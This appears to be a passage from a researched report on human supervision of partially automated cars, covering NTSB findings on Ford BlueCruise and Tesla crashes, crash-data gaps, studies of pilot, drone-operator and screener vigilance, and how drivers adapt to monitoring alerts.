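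BlueCruise alerted the driver 26 seconds before impact, and three seconds later it registered her eyes as back on the road. For the last five seconds, it recorded with high confidence that she was looking at the windscreen. But an image from the same camera shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators had another person hold a phone in the same position in a similar car. Whenever that person looked at the phone, the system classified them as looking through the windscreen.

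This case is weak evidence about supervision because the driver had been drinking. The NTSB estimates her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice the legal limit of 0.08, and a test also found the active ingredient of cannabis. A driver that drunk could have hit the Hyundai without any automation. Crashes involving alcohol-impaired driving accounted for roughly 30% of US road deaths between 2020 and 2023. Hands-free automation may have made it easier to use a phone, but we can't separate that effect from the effect of alcohol using one crash.

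Her speed also affected how much time she had to react. The road's curve limited the line of sight to about 524 feet (160 metres). To stop within that distance, a driver would have to start braking hard within about 2.8 seconds at 71 mph, or 6.5 seconds at the speed limit. Another car also swerved around the stopped vehicles just before the crash and may have hidden them from her until then.

In the San Antonio crash, police found no sign that the Ford driver was drunk, but the driver of the stopped Honda had a blood alcohol level about four times the legal limit, which may be why he had stopped there.

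### Why the cars did not brake

The Fords failed without warning, partly by design. Above 65 mph, their adaptive cruise control does not slow the car for a stationary vehicle that the sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this limit to prevent sudden braking for signs and bridges. Automatic emergency braking has no such cut-off, but it acts only when the camera and radar together give high confidence. Ford told investigators it would not expect that level of confidence for a stationary vehicle at night at such speeds. In Philadelphia, the sensors first registered the Hyundai as a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact.

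The NTSB ruled out inexperience as a factor in San Antonio because the owner had bought the car new and driven it more than 11,000 miles. But that experience would have taught him about the 65 mph cut-off only if he had come up behind a stopped vehicle at high speed. The owner's manual does not mention the cut-off, and drivers who don't know about it can't choose to supervise more closely near it.

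The NTSB found that the probable cause of the San Antonio crash was the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, probably by the navigation screen. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on the automation. The contributing factors were the Honda's position and the car's inability to detect the Honda. For the Philadelphia crash, the NTSB gave the probable cause as the effects of alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, along with distraction, probably by a phone, and overreliance on the automation. It listed speeding and Ford's decision to let BlueCruise run without the feature that limits speed as contributing factors.

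The NTSB asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, to require monitoring systems that count repeated short glances and can distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in front of it. It also wants cars to record what the automation was doing and to notify the manufacturer after a crash. It asked Ford to improve its monitoring, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and allow less speeding. It asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on how manufacturers should design partial automation. The NTSB also repeated its call for alcohol detection in all new cars.

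### The same failure since 2016

The NTSB had been investigating crashes like these for years. In 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into the side of a lorry crossing the highway near Williston, Florida. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, while an operator paid by Uber to supervise the car sat behind the wheel. Five days later, another Tesla on Autopilot steered out of its lane and into a barrier in Mountain View, California.

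| Crash | Supervisor | Check on the supervisor | What the supervisor was doing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, 2016 | Tesla driver | Force on the steering wheel | Unknown, but the car sensed hands for 25 seconds of 37 minutes on Autopilot |
| Mountain View, 2018 | Tesla driver | Force on the steering wheel | Playing a game on a phone |
| Tempe, 2018 | Paid operator | Cabin video that managers rarely reviewed | Looking at a phone |
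| San Antonio, 2024 | Ford owner | Camera | Looking at the navigation screen |
| Philadelphia, 2024 | Ford driver | Camera | Probably looking at a phone, after drinking |

In all five cases, the automation failed without a useful warning while the supervisor was paying little or no attention to it, and the check on the supervisor did not correct this inattention in time.

The Tempe operator was trained and was being paid to watch, so inexperience and carelessness among private drivers can't explain the whole pattern. She looked up about a second before impact. The car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. In the Mountain View crash, the automation created the danger by steering the wrong way, so supervisors have to watch the car as well as the road.

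The NTSB found inattention stemming from overreliance in all its earlier investigations of partial automation. In several of the cases, investigators inferred that the driver had disengaged because he or she did not respond to an obvious hazard. But a driver who watched the hazard and expected the car to brake, as some of the Volvo drivers did, would leave the same record. The San Antonio data are valuable because they show where the driver was looking.

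### How long hazards had been visible

NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in its investigation of Autopilot, which it closed in April 2024. It identified 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or other obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to. In 59 crashes the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, and in 19 of those for at least ten. Most drivers did not brake or steer until the last second before the crash, if at all.

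At 120 km/h, a driver who can see a hazard five seconds ahead has about 2.6 seconds before they must brake hard to avoid it. With ten seconds of visibility, they have about 7.6 seconds. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to react, they would have to look elsewhere or wait for the car to act for about six seconds to miss their chance to avoid a hazard visible for ten. That is much longer than the two-second glances that worry most researchers, so at least some of these crashes involved drivers who had stopped supervising or who trusted the car to act.

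These figures are consistent with the MIT team's finding of no late responses. If owners had driven a billion miles on Autopilot, which is a low estimate, 211 crashes would be one every 4.7 million miles. At that rate, the MIT team would almost certainly have seen no such crashes in the 112,400 Autopilot miles it recorded, even if its drivers were typical.

### Poor visibility and sleeping drivers

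NHTSA is now investigating how well FSD, which relies on cameras, works in sun glare, fog and dust, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, the stage at which it has enough evidence to suspect a defect. The analysis covers 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* reports that one of the crashes was fatal.

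NHTSA found that FSD had failed to recognise the poor visibility and had alerted drivers only just before impact. In several crashes, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla said a software update would have affected about a third of the crashes, but the agency was not convinced that updates had fixed the problem. An engineering analysis can still end without NHTSA finding a defect.

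Poor visibility also limits what a good supervisor can do. A driver at 120 km/h who can see 100 metres ahead has about 0.6 seconds before hard braking becomes too late, and nobody reliably takes over that fast. The driver's only real protection is to slow down or switch the system off before the hazard appears. Avoiding these crashes therefore depends on self-regulation as much as on reaction, and a late alert doesn't help the driver self-regulate.

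Other drivers may not have been supervising at all. *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Democratic congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi called on federal officials to act over Tesla drivers who fall asleep. He cited 43 videos found by NBC News, 17 of them from 2026, that appear to show people asleep in moving Teslas. He also asked whether NHTSA had tested Tesla's safeguards against sunglasses, hats or a blocked cabin camera. Tesla had strengthened those safeguards in a 2023 recall.

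The videos suggest that the safeguards can fail, but they can't show how often, because people film what looks shocking, and a driver whose eyes are closed in a short clip may not be asleep. A crash the following month may be more informative. On 13 October, a Tesla drove through cones and flares on a closed motorway in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked patrol car, seriously injuring two officers. Digital Trends reports that the 22-year-old driver told investigators he had been asleep with FSD on. Nobody had independently confirmed that FSD was active, but the car's logs could show whether it was.

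### What federal crash reports leave out

Since 2021 NHTSA has required manufacturers to report serious crashes if partial automation was in use within 30 seconds of the collision. By the end of 2025 Tesla had filed 2,439 reports, about 85% of the total, while Ford had filed 35. This roughly 70-fold difference does not measure how well Tesla drivers supervise compared with Ford drivers.

Much of the gap comes from how companies learn about crashes. Tesla's cars send crash data to the company, and 83% of its reports came from this data. Ford's data programmes did not transmit whether an airbag had gone off. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the NTSB contacted the company. The NTSB concludes that the federal database probably misses many crashes. Among 2023 models from nine large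 manufacturers other than Tesla, 54% had lane centring, so crashes in many other cars could go unreported.

The crash reports that are filed can contain very little information. In September, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two cases in which Teslas had been stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla had redacted the reasons why they were stationary. In October, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported on a crash that killed an oncoming driver in New Jersey. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) followed in November.

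One of the crashes in the November coverage closely resembles the BlueCruise cases. Playtech's *Șase decese în două accidente Tesla din SUA* describes a Tesla Model 3 that hit an overturned lorry on a Florida motorway before 4 a.m. on 31 May, at a recorded speed of about 114 km/h. The crash killed two of the car's passengers and a man who had stopped to help the lorry driver. Tesla confirmed that driver assistance was engaged but withheld the description of the crash, the software version and information on whether the conditions suited the system. The public record therefore doesn't show whether the driver was looking at the road or whether the car gave an alert.

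Even when the automation is recorded as "engaged", the driver may have been in control at impact. UA.News' *Tesla confirms driver-assistance system was active 30 seconds before fatal crash* notes that the New Jersey driver may have taken over before the car crossed the median. At 120 km/h, a car covers a kilometre in 30 seconds. NHTSA's rule needs to cover some period before impact, because otherwise it would miss crashes in which the automation switched off just beforehand. A driver's intervention can also be wrong. In July, Campbell (2026) reported in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash* that the driver had overridden FSD by pressing the accelerator.

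### Why counts are not rates

To learn whether supervised automation is safer than ordinary driving, researchers have to divide crashes by miles, and the miles have to be comparable. Drivers mostly use automation on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. In this invented example, automation raises the crash rate by 20% on both kinds of road:

| | Motorway crashes per million miles | City crashes per million miles | Share of miles on motorways | Overall crashes per million miles |
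|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation on | 0.6 | 3.6 | 90% | 0.90 |
| Automation off | 0.5 | 3.0 | 30% | 2.25 |

The overall crash rate is 60% lower with automation on, even though automation makes every road more dangerous. Differences between drivers can distort the comparison in the same way. People who buy new cars with these systems may be older or wealthier than average, and their cars have better brakes, headlights and crash protection. Drivers also switch the automation off when the road gets difficult, as the Utah commuters did, so crashes in bad conditions tend to be counted under manual driving.

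Even a perfectly matched crash rate would not measure how well people supervise, because it reflects the car and the driver together. Suppose 100 hazards arise over some distance. A manual driver misses two of them (2%). An automated car handles 90 itself, and its supervisor misses two of the other ten (20%). The crash rates are the same, but the supervisor is ten times as likely to miss a hazard that needs a response. The crash rate may be all that matters to someone choosing a car, but it can hide whether people stay ready to take over.

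### Studies that compare similar cars

Jessica Cicchino of IIHS (2024) dealt with some of these problems by comparing similar cars with and without partial automation. According to the NTSB's summary, she studied Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. The comparison cars were the same or similar models with only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking and lane departure warnings. After she controlled for factors such as headlight quality and visibility, the cars with partial automation did not have lower crash rates. She concluded that partial automation is mainly a convenience. In 2024, the Highway Loss Data Institute, an IIHS affiliate that analyses insurance claims, also found little sign of an extra safety benefit from partial automation.

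The choice of comparison is a strength of this work. Other research has found that collision warnings and emergency braking reduce crashes, and most cars with partial automation have both. Comparing these cars with cars that have neither would make lane centring look safer than it is, because the warnings and braking would also prevent crashes.

The lack of a measured benefit doesn't show that these systems cause harm, and the studies could easily miss an effect in either direction. They compare cars with and without the system, regardless of whether it was on. If drivers used it for 10% of their miles and it raised the crash rate by 30% while in use, the cars' total crash rate would rise by only 3%. To detect a difference that small, researchers would need about 18,000 crashes in each group. The systems may have no effect, or their steering may prevent some crashes while inattentive drivers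 cause others. The studies also cover early systems, which required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and steered less well than current ones.

Better estimates would need the miles each car travels with the automation on, by type of road. After the Williston crash, the NTSB asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report those miles along with their crashes. In 2026 the NTSB closed that request, judging NHTSA's response unacceptable. The recommendations that replaced it cover crash notification and data recording, but not mileage.

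## Evidence from aviation, rail, screening and other supervised automation

Airline pilots supervised automatic systems decades before car owners did. Train drivers and baggage screeners also watch for rare events, and their employers train them to do it. If these professionals stay ready, ordinary drivers might learn to do the same; otherwise, training alone is unlikely to solve the problem in cars.

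### Automation that always behaves the same way

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people run a flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe in more detail what appears to be the first of the 1993 paper's two experiments. The 24 participants used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred, and pumped fuel between tanks to keep two of them at a set level. The computer did a third task, watching four gauges for faults.

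A fault moved a gauge's pointer away from its usual central position. When the automation detected one, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation missed one (a silent failure), the green "OK" light stayed on, which made the fault harder to spot, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

Each ten-minute block contained 16 faults. For one group the automation was equally reliable in every block, catching 14 faults (87.5%) for half the participants and nine (56.25%) for the other half. For the second group its reliability alternated between these two levels from block to block. The experimenters told all participants that the automation was imperfect and that they had to catch any faults it missed, but also asked them to focus on the other two tasks.

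The groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. In every later block, people whose automation varied in reliability caught more of the faults it missed than people whose automation had constant reliability. The varying-reliability group's detection rate passed 80% after the fourth block, while the constant-reliability group's rate stayed low. The experimenters shut the automation off for the last 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group then improved but did not catch up with the other group.

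The two groups did equally well at tracking and fuel management, so the better monitors had not neglected their other work. Both had also monitored the gauges well by hand during training. The number of faults alone can't explain the gap in monitoring. The varying automation left people two faults in one block and seven in the next, an average of 4.5, and the constant group as a whole faced the same average. Moray's objection, that someone who rarely checks a reliable machine may be checking it often enough, therefore explains little here.

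More surprisingly, whether the constant level was high or low made no significant difference. People with the worse automation had a fault to catch about every 85 seconds and still missed many. But each of these subgroups probably had only six people, so an effect of reliability itself could easily have gone undetected.

When watching the gauges was their only task, people detected faults very efficiently, whatever the pattern of reliability, and the complacency effect disappeared. This suggests that automation is most dangerous when the driver has something else to do. But more than a quarter of the Volvo test-track drivers hit the obstacle even though they had no other task. The people who missed gauge faults while doing other tasks probably weren't looking when the pointer moved, whereas the Volvo drivers were looking and waited for the car to act.

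The 1992 report also describes an experiment on taking back control. People did a task by hand for ten minutes, let the computer do it for ten, then took it back, and performed about as well afterwards as before. This result agrees with the later test-track study in which drivers coped well after no more than 15 minutes of automation. Neither study is strong evidence about longer periods of automation.

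*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, reports that complacency affects experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not overcome it.

### What pilots think about while the aircraft flies itself

Casner and Schooler (2014), in *Thoughts in flight*, asked 18 Boeing 747 pilots what they were thinking about during a simulated arrival into New York's Kennedy airport. Every two minutes, each pilot classed the current thought as being about the task at hand, about the flight more broadly (such as planning ahead), or about something else entirely. Pilots chose how much to automate. At the higher level, the flight computer worked out when to descend, and at the lower level the pilot did. These are the shares of the 144 answers:

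| Situation | Task at hand | Rest of the flight | Unrelated to the flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower level of automation | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| Higher level of automation | 27% | 56% | 18% |
| Missing an altitude or speed target | 50% | 43% | 7% |
| Meeting the target | 26% | 53% | 21% |
| Hands on the automation's controls | 47% | 51% | 2% |
| Hands off the controls | 24% | 52% | 25% |

With more automation, pilots thought less about the immediate task and more about the rest of the flight, as designers had hoped, and their minds did not wander more. Mind-wandering depended on whether the flight was going well and whether their hands were busy. If the same is true of drivers, they will have more chances to daydream when the car drives smoothly, even if they use it as intended.

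Only 24 answers came from the lower level of automation, so the comparison between levels is fairly weak. The flight was also short and demanding, and the pilots knew someone was assessing them. *Thoughts in flight* argues that their minds probably wander more on long, real flights.

*The retention of manual flying skills among airline pilots* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) examined what pilots forget when automation does the work. Pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. How much trouble they had tended to vary with how often their minds wandered under automation. Bainbridge had predicted that both physical skill and knowledge would fade, but in these pilots only the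 knowledge did.

### One in four callouts missed

In 1972 the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 became absorbed in a landing-gear light that had failed to come on because its bulb had burned out. While they worked on it, they didn't notice that the aircraft was slowly descending, and it crashed in the Florida Everglades. Airlines responded by making one of the two pilots responsible for monitoring, which includes calling out when the aircraft nears or leaves an assigned altitude.

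Casner and Schooler (2015), in *Vigilance impossible*, tested how reliably pilots make callouts while monitoring a descent. Sixteen Boeing 747 pilots, with an average of almost 18,000 flying hours, monitored simulated descents of about 16 minutes. They missed 35 of 142 callouts (25%), and only one pilot made all nine. The other pilot in the cockpit was working for the experimenters and did not volunteer help, so a normal crew might have caught some of the missed callouts.

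Performance did not decline significantly across the first, second and third callouts of a descent. Interruptions reduced it much more. Pilots made 93 of 113 callouts (82%) when they were only monitoring, but 11 of 26 (42%) when they were talking or operating equipment as the callout was due. They apparently did not try to finish other tasks before a callout.

The experimenters also asked pilots what they were thinking about roughly every two minutes. At 114 of 318 checks (36%), pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight. Their minds wandered as readily at the start of a descent as later. Casner and Schooler suggest that experienced pilots already know how rarely they will be needed, and don't have to learn this during the session. The Tesla owners in the MIT recordings likewise looked away more as soon as Autopilot came on.

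These checks are a rare direct test of whether pilots regulate their own attention. Pilots' minds wandered at 61 of 143 checks (43%) when no callout was coming up, and still at 51 of 170 (30%) when one was. Pilots do choose quieter moments to daydream, but the difference is modest. A driver who timed glances away from the road no better than this would often be looking away when something happened.

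It is unclear whether mind wandering caused the missed callouts. During arrivals, when callouts follow closely on one another, pilots who reported unrelated thoughts soon after a callout was due had made 15 of 22 callouts, while those who reported thinking about the flight had made 53 of 58. During approaches, which have longer gaps between callouts, pilots with unrelated thoughts had made 12 of 13, and those thinking about the flight had made 16 of 23. Casner and Schooler conclude that pilots used the gaps to let their minds wander safely. But pilots were asked about their thoughts after the callout was due, so they may have relaxed only after making it. Casner and Schooler also attribute 23 of the 35 misses to distraction or mind wandering, which is probably too high because some misses would coincide with wandering by chance.

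The role of monitor itself seemed to make pilots' minds wander more. With the highest level of automation, both jobs consisted largely of watching the automation, but pilots reported unrelated thoughts at 41 of 101 checks when they were monitoring and 19 of 90 when they were nominally flying. Another count in the same paper gives 34 of 102 for monitoring, which would make the gap smaller. Feeling responsible for the flight may help people keep their minds on it.

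### Four hours with a drone

Military drone operators have longer quiet periods than airline pilots do on a descent. MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* reports that a shift on the Predator, an armed drone, can last 12 hours, much of it spent watching a single place.

*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Cummings, Mastracchio and colleagues, 2013) studied people who supervised simulated drones for four hours. They had to give the automation input every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. According to MIT News, participants supervised four drones, choosing areas to search and identifying the targets the drones found. The researchers filmed them throughout and noted when they turned away to read a book, check a phone or get a snack.

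Participants were distracted almost half the time and became less able to stay focused on the task as the hours passed. Yet they generally responded faster to events as the session went on, perhaps because they had learned the task. The best performer was attentive for most of the session. The second-best scored only 1% lower despite being distracted for almost a third of it, because he switched back to the screen often enough to help when the automation required his input. Four of the top five performers were distracted more than a third of the time.

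This is functional vigilance, measured by performance, without continuous attention. MIT News reports that people performed better "with a little distraction," but the experiment does not show that distraction helps, because participants were not randomly assigned to be distracted. The best performer was also the most attentive. Hart's 2010 thesis, *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, which appears to analyse the same experiment, found that more directed attention predicted better performance. Skilled participants may have performed well despite being distracted.

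Other drone simulations have found the usual vigilance decrement, including one by Gunn and others described in *Vigilance and Automation* (Wohleber and colleagues, 2019). Real crews are harder to study because they are often exhausted. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that a survey of Predator crews in December 2006 found "a pervasive problem with chronic fatigue", essentially unchanged since an earlier survey that year. If such a crew misses something late in a shift, the cause could be monotonous monitoring, lack of sleep or both.

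### Trains that drive themselves

On many metro lines the train accelerates, brakes and stops at stations automatically, while a driver operates the doors and watches the track. This arrangement is the closest parallel to partial automation in a car, but there is little evidence on how well these drivers watch. Experiments on semi-automated train operation have found that vigilance declines over time, as it does in other monitoring tasks.

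A crash on the Washington Metro in June 2009 shows why a vigilant supervisor may not be enough. The signalling system failed to detect a stationary train, and a second train running automatically continued towards it at speed. The second train's operator had no warning of the failure and could see the stationary train only from a short distance. She applied the emergency brakes, but too late to stop, and she and eight passengers died. Trains need much longer than cars to stop, and their drivers cannot steer around an obstacle.

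### When targets become rare

Baggage screeners and radiologists search image after image for something that is almost never there. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered images for a tool and varied how many images contained one. People missed a larger share of the tools when tools were rarer. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. The last column works out how many targets they would miss in 10,000 images at each rate:

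| Images containing a target | Targets missed | Missed per 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 350 |
| 10% | 16% | 160 |
| 1% | 30% | 30 |

Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff challenged this result in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007). They suspected that people had become so used to answering "no" that they pressed the key too hastily. When people could correct their last answer, the effect largely vanished. But Michael Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe used more realistic images of baggage in *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed* (2009), and people still missed rare targets even though they could correct their answers. Hasty key presses therefore explain some of the misses in simple searches, but not the whole effect.

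Experts at work also miss more targets when targets are rare. For *If you don't find it often, you often don't find it* (2013), Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer into a hospital's normal screening over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half of the mammograms showed cancer, they missed 12%. The two settings differed in other ways too, so rarity may not explain all of the gap.

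In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed more targets when targets were rare. They attributed this to a stricter criterion, meaning that people needed more evidence before they said "yes", rather than to a loss of sensitivity. The NTSB's San Antonio report cites experiments in which people watching brief road clips also missed more hazards when hazards were rare.

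Wolfe's figures are also relevant to whether better automation makes supervised driving safer. Targets become 50 times rarer from the first row of the table to the last, but the miss rate rises only about fourfold, so the number of missed targets falls by more than 90%.

Drivers can get only so much worse at catching hazards, because they can't miss more than 100% of them. If drivers already miss 30%, any improvement that makes hazards more than 3.3 times rarer must reduce the number missed per mile. If they miss only 5%, hazards would have to become more than 20 times rarer to guarantee a reduction. Modest improvements to systems whose drivers are very attentive therefore most need checking. The calculation assumes that missed hazards are equally severe and that drivers don't start using the system on harder roads.

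### How these jobs compare with driving

These are typical conditions, and they vary within each job:

| Setting | Time budget | Training | Second supervisor | How often the person is needed | Feedback after a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline cockpit | Often minutes, but seconds near the ground | Extensive, with regular simulator tests | Another pilot | Routine checks every few minutes, rare failures | Often prompt, from the other pilot or air traffic control |
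| Military drone | Varies with the mission | Professional | Usually another crew member | Every 10 to 30 minutes in the MIT experiment | Depends on the mission |
| Automatic metro | Seconds for an obstacle in view | Professional | Control room, with a limited view of the track | Doors at every station, rare failures | Little, unless an incident follows |
| Baggage or cancer screening | Usually enough to look again | Professional | Sometimes a second reader | Judgment on every image, rare targets | Often late or absent |
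| Partially automated car | A few seconds | Usually none | None | From several times an hour to once in hundreds of miles | None if the car copes or luck intervenes |

Extra time helps only if the supervisor checks before that time runs out. Hart notes that in 2009 a Northwest Airlines crew flew 150 miles past their destination, which would take 18 minutes at 500 mph. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes a longer lapse on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation failed, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

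A second supervisor can catch what the first misses. If two people each missed 25% of events independently, only about 6% of events would be missed by both. But the same distraction or false assumption can affect both people, as it did on Eastern 401. In 2013 an Asiana airliner slowed to an unsafe speed and crashed at San Francisco. Casner and Schooler point out that it carried four pilots instead of the usual two, and that an instrument in plain view showed its speed. Airlines' good safety record is weak evidence of how well one person monitors, because it also depends on other people and on having more time, and a driver usually has neither.

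The drone operator's strategy of looking away for long periods and checking back wouldn't work on the road. It worked for him because he rarely had to act in the simulation and could respond late when he did. In the motorway example, a driver can look away for only about two seconds. Checking back every 30 seconds would be useless against a stopped lorry, even if the driver never missed a check.

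The findings about lapses transfer better to driving. Skilled pilots missed routine callouts while experimenters watched them, and radiologists missed cancers in images they had good reason to examine closely. Untrained drivers have no obvious protection against such lapses, although fear of a crash may make them more careful than pilots in a simulator. Wolfe's result on rare targets has the most direct support, because people watching road clips showed a similar pattern.

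Parasuraman's experiment casts some doubt on the idea that frequent failures kept the MIT study's Tesla drivers alert. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, participants missed gauge faults even though these were far more frequent than the tricky situations the Tesla drivers faced. Early Autopilot may have been more like the experiment's varying-reliability condition, since its performance changed with the road and the software. If so, drivers could become less attentive once a system behaves more consistently, even before its failures become rare. But the simulated faults put no one in danger, and ten minutes at one level of reliability is a poor model of months with the same car.

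The study of pilots' manual skills is more reassuring, because it found that pilots kept their control skills despite little practice. Drivers usually get more practice, so they are likely to remember how to avoid a stopped vehicle. The larger problem is the time they need to notice the vehicle and decide that their car won't brake. Pilots still have this problem of noticing and deciding, despite their professional experience.

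## What keeps supervisors ready: trials of countermeasures and the rules built on them

An airline crew has a second pilot to catch the first one's lapses, but the driver of a partially automated car usually has only a driver monitoring system and its alerts. Alerts change what drivers do. When researchers followed new Tesla drivers for a month, the drivers left fewer alerts unanswered for long periods but spent more time with their hands off the wheel, so it is unclear whether they supervised any better.

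### Sensing hands, heads and eyes

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) point out in *Finding windows of opportunity* that no car on the market can tell what its driver is thinking. Manufacturers therefore have to infer attention from behaviour, and many use a sensor in the steering wheel. A torque sensor measures turning force, so it misses a hand that rests on the wheel without moving it, and it can mistake a knee for a hand. AgriNews (2023) reports that some Tesla drivers found this kind of monitoring easy to fool. A capacitive sensor detects touch instead of force.

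Cameras can track a driver's head, eyes or both. *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024), the test protocol of the insurance institute IIHS, checks head and eye tracking separately. In one test, the driver tilts their head down. In another, the driver faces forward and lowers only their eyes to the centre of the steering wheel. The system passes each test if it issues an alert within 15 seconds.

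The institute's engineers also try to defeat the monitoring. They cover the camera with black foil, hide the driver's face behind cheesecloth draped over a baseball cap, and attach a weight to the steering wheel. With hands-free systems, the driver holds a foam block the size of a phone, because hands holding something are not ready to steer. According to IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), none of the first 14 systems met all the monitoring requirements. Ford's two systems came closest, reacting at once to a covered lens or face but failing to detect that the driver's hands were busy.

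The engineers test in daylight, on straight roads and in good weather, and they don't let drivers wear sunglasses when a test involves tracking their eyes. A system could therefore do well in these tests but poorly on a night drive.

Even a camera that tracked gaze perfectly couldn't confirm that a driver was ready to take over, because readiness depends partly on what the driver expects the car to do. The Volvo drivers who waited for the car to brake were looking at the obstacle. A camera is more useful for detecting that a driver isn't ready, since someone who has been looking at their lap for several seconds is unlikely to respond in time to a hazard that has just appeared.

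### How a driver can avoid every alert

Suppose a car alerts its driver after they look away from the road for five continuous seconds. A driver reading a long message repeatedly looks down for four seconds and up for one. Their eyes are off the road 80% of the time, but they never get an alert because each look at the road restarts the count. Ford's BlueCruise had this weakness in the San Antonio crash.

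In the motorway example from the first section, a driver had about 2.1 seconds to look back at the road after a stopped vehicle came into view. The driver with the phone will look back too late if the vehicle appears in the first 1.9 seconds of a four-second look away. That is 1.9 seconds out of every five, so they will be too late to brake for 38% of vehicles that appear at random moments. The real figure could be higher, because the calculation assumes they recognise the danger as soon as they look up.

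An engineer could add a second rule that triggers an alert when off-road glances add up to 10 seconds within any 30. The driver with the phone would then get an alert after 12 seconds. A driver who checks a mirror for one second in every five would reach only six seconds and get no alert.

Neither rule would catch a driver who looks away once, for four seconds, at the wrong moment. A two-second limit would, but it would produce many unnecessary alerts. In the MIT recordings of Autopilot drivers, 22% of glances down or to the centre console lasted longer than two seconds, and none of the recorded episodes was critical.

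After the BlueCruise crashes, the NTSB (2026) recommended a rule that adds up short glances away from the road. In its April letters to NHTSA and Ford, it also asked for alerts that use more than one sense and are timed to minimize how long drivers look away. It did not specify how many seconds of looking away should trigger a warning.

### A month with Autopilot's reminders

Mueller and colleagues from IIHS and MIT used cameras and vehicle data to see how drivers adapt to such alerts. Fourteen people, 12 of them men, each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. None had used partial automation before. The cars had driver-facing cameras, but at the time Autopilot monitored drivers only with the torque sensor.

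Autopilot's first reminder was a silent one, with a small grey icon of hands on a wheel on the central screen, a flashing blue light, and a message asking the driver to turn the wheel slightly. If the driver didn't respond, the icon turned red and a tone sounded, usually after about 15 seconds. Two more tones could follow. In the last stage, a continuous tone sounded, the car slowed down, and Autopilot became unavailable for the rest of the drive. Autopilot sometimes skipped stages.

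Drivers could cancel the reminder without looking at the road, by nudging the steering wheel, turning a scroll wheel on it or pressing a stalk. In 126 cases they moved the steering wheel with a knee or another part of the body.

The drivers covered 12,161 miles on Autopilot and set off 3,858 reminders, about one every three miles. In 98% of cases they responded before the first stage escalated. Their behaviour changed over the month:

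| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 Autopilot miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Average length of a first-stage reminder | 3.45 s | 3.08 s |
| Average length of an escalated reminder | 15.6 s | 16.3 s |
| Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel | 80% | 43% |
| Lockouts, all drivers | 9 | 1 |

In the first week, most reminders went to drivers who were already touching the wheel. A reminder therefore often meant that the driver had not turned the wheel, and it was poor evidence that they had stopped supervising.

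### More attentive, or better at satisfying the sensor?

The rate of escalated reminders fell by 64%, which suggests that drivers became more attentive, or at least stopped ignoring the car for long periods. The study recorded only 72 escalated reminders, so the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 83%.

Most of the other changes suggest that drivers had learned the sensor's limits. The rate of first-stage reminders rose by 26%, though it should also have fallen if drivers had become more attentive in general. In the recordings around these reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points from the first week to the fourth, and activities unrelated to driving, such as handling a phone, rose by nine points. Drivers who took both hands off again after a reminder did so about a second sooner in the fourth week than in the first.

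Drivers seem to have replaced a few long violations with many short ones. Multiplying the rates in the table by the average lengths gives about 970 seconds of reminders per 1,000 miles in the first week and 1,040 in the fourth. Escalated reminders account for about 66 of those seconds in the first week and 24 in the fourth. The change is still useful if the longest lapses are the most dangerous, but it is not a general improvement in supervision.

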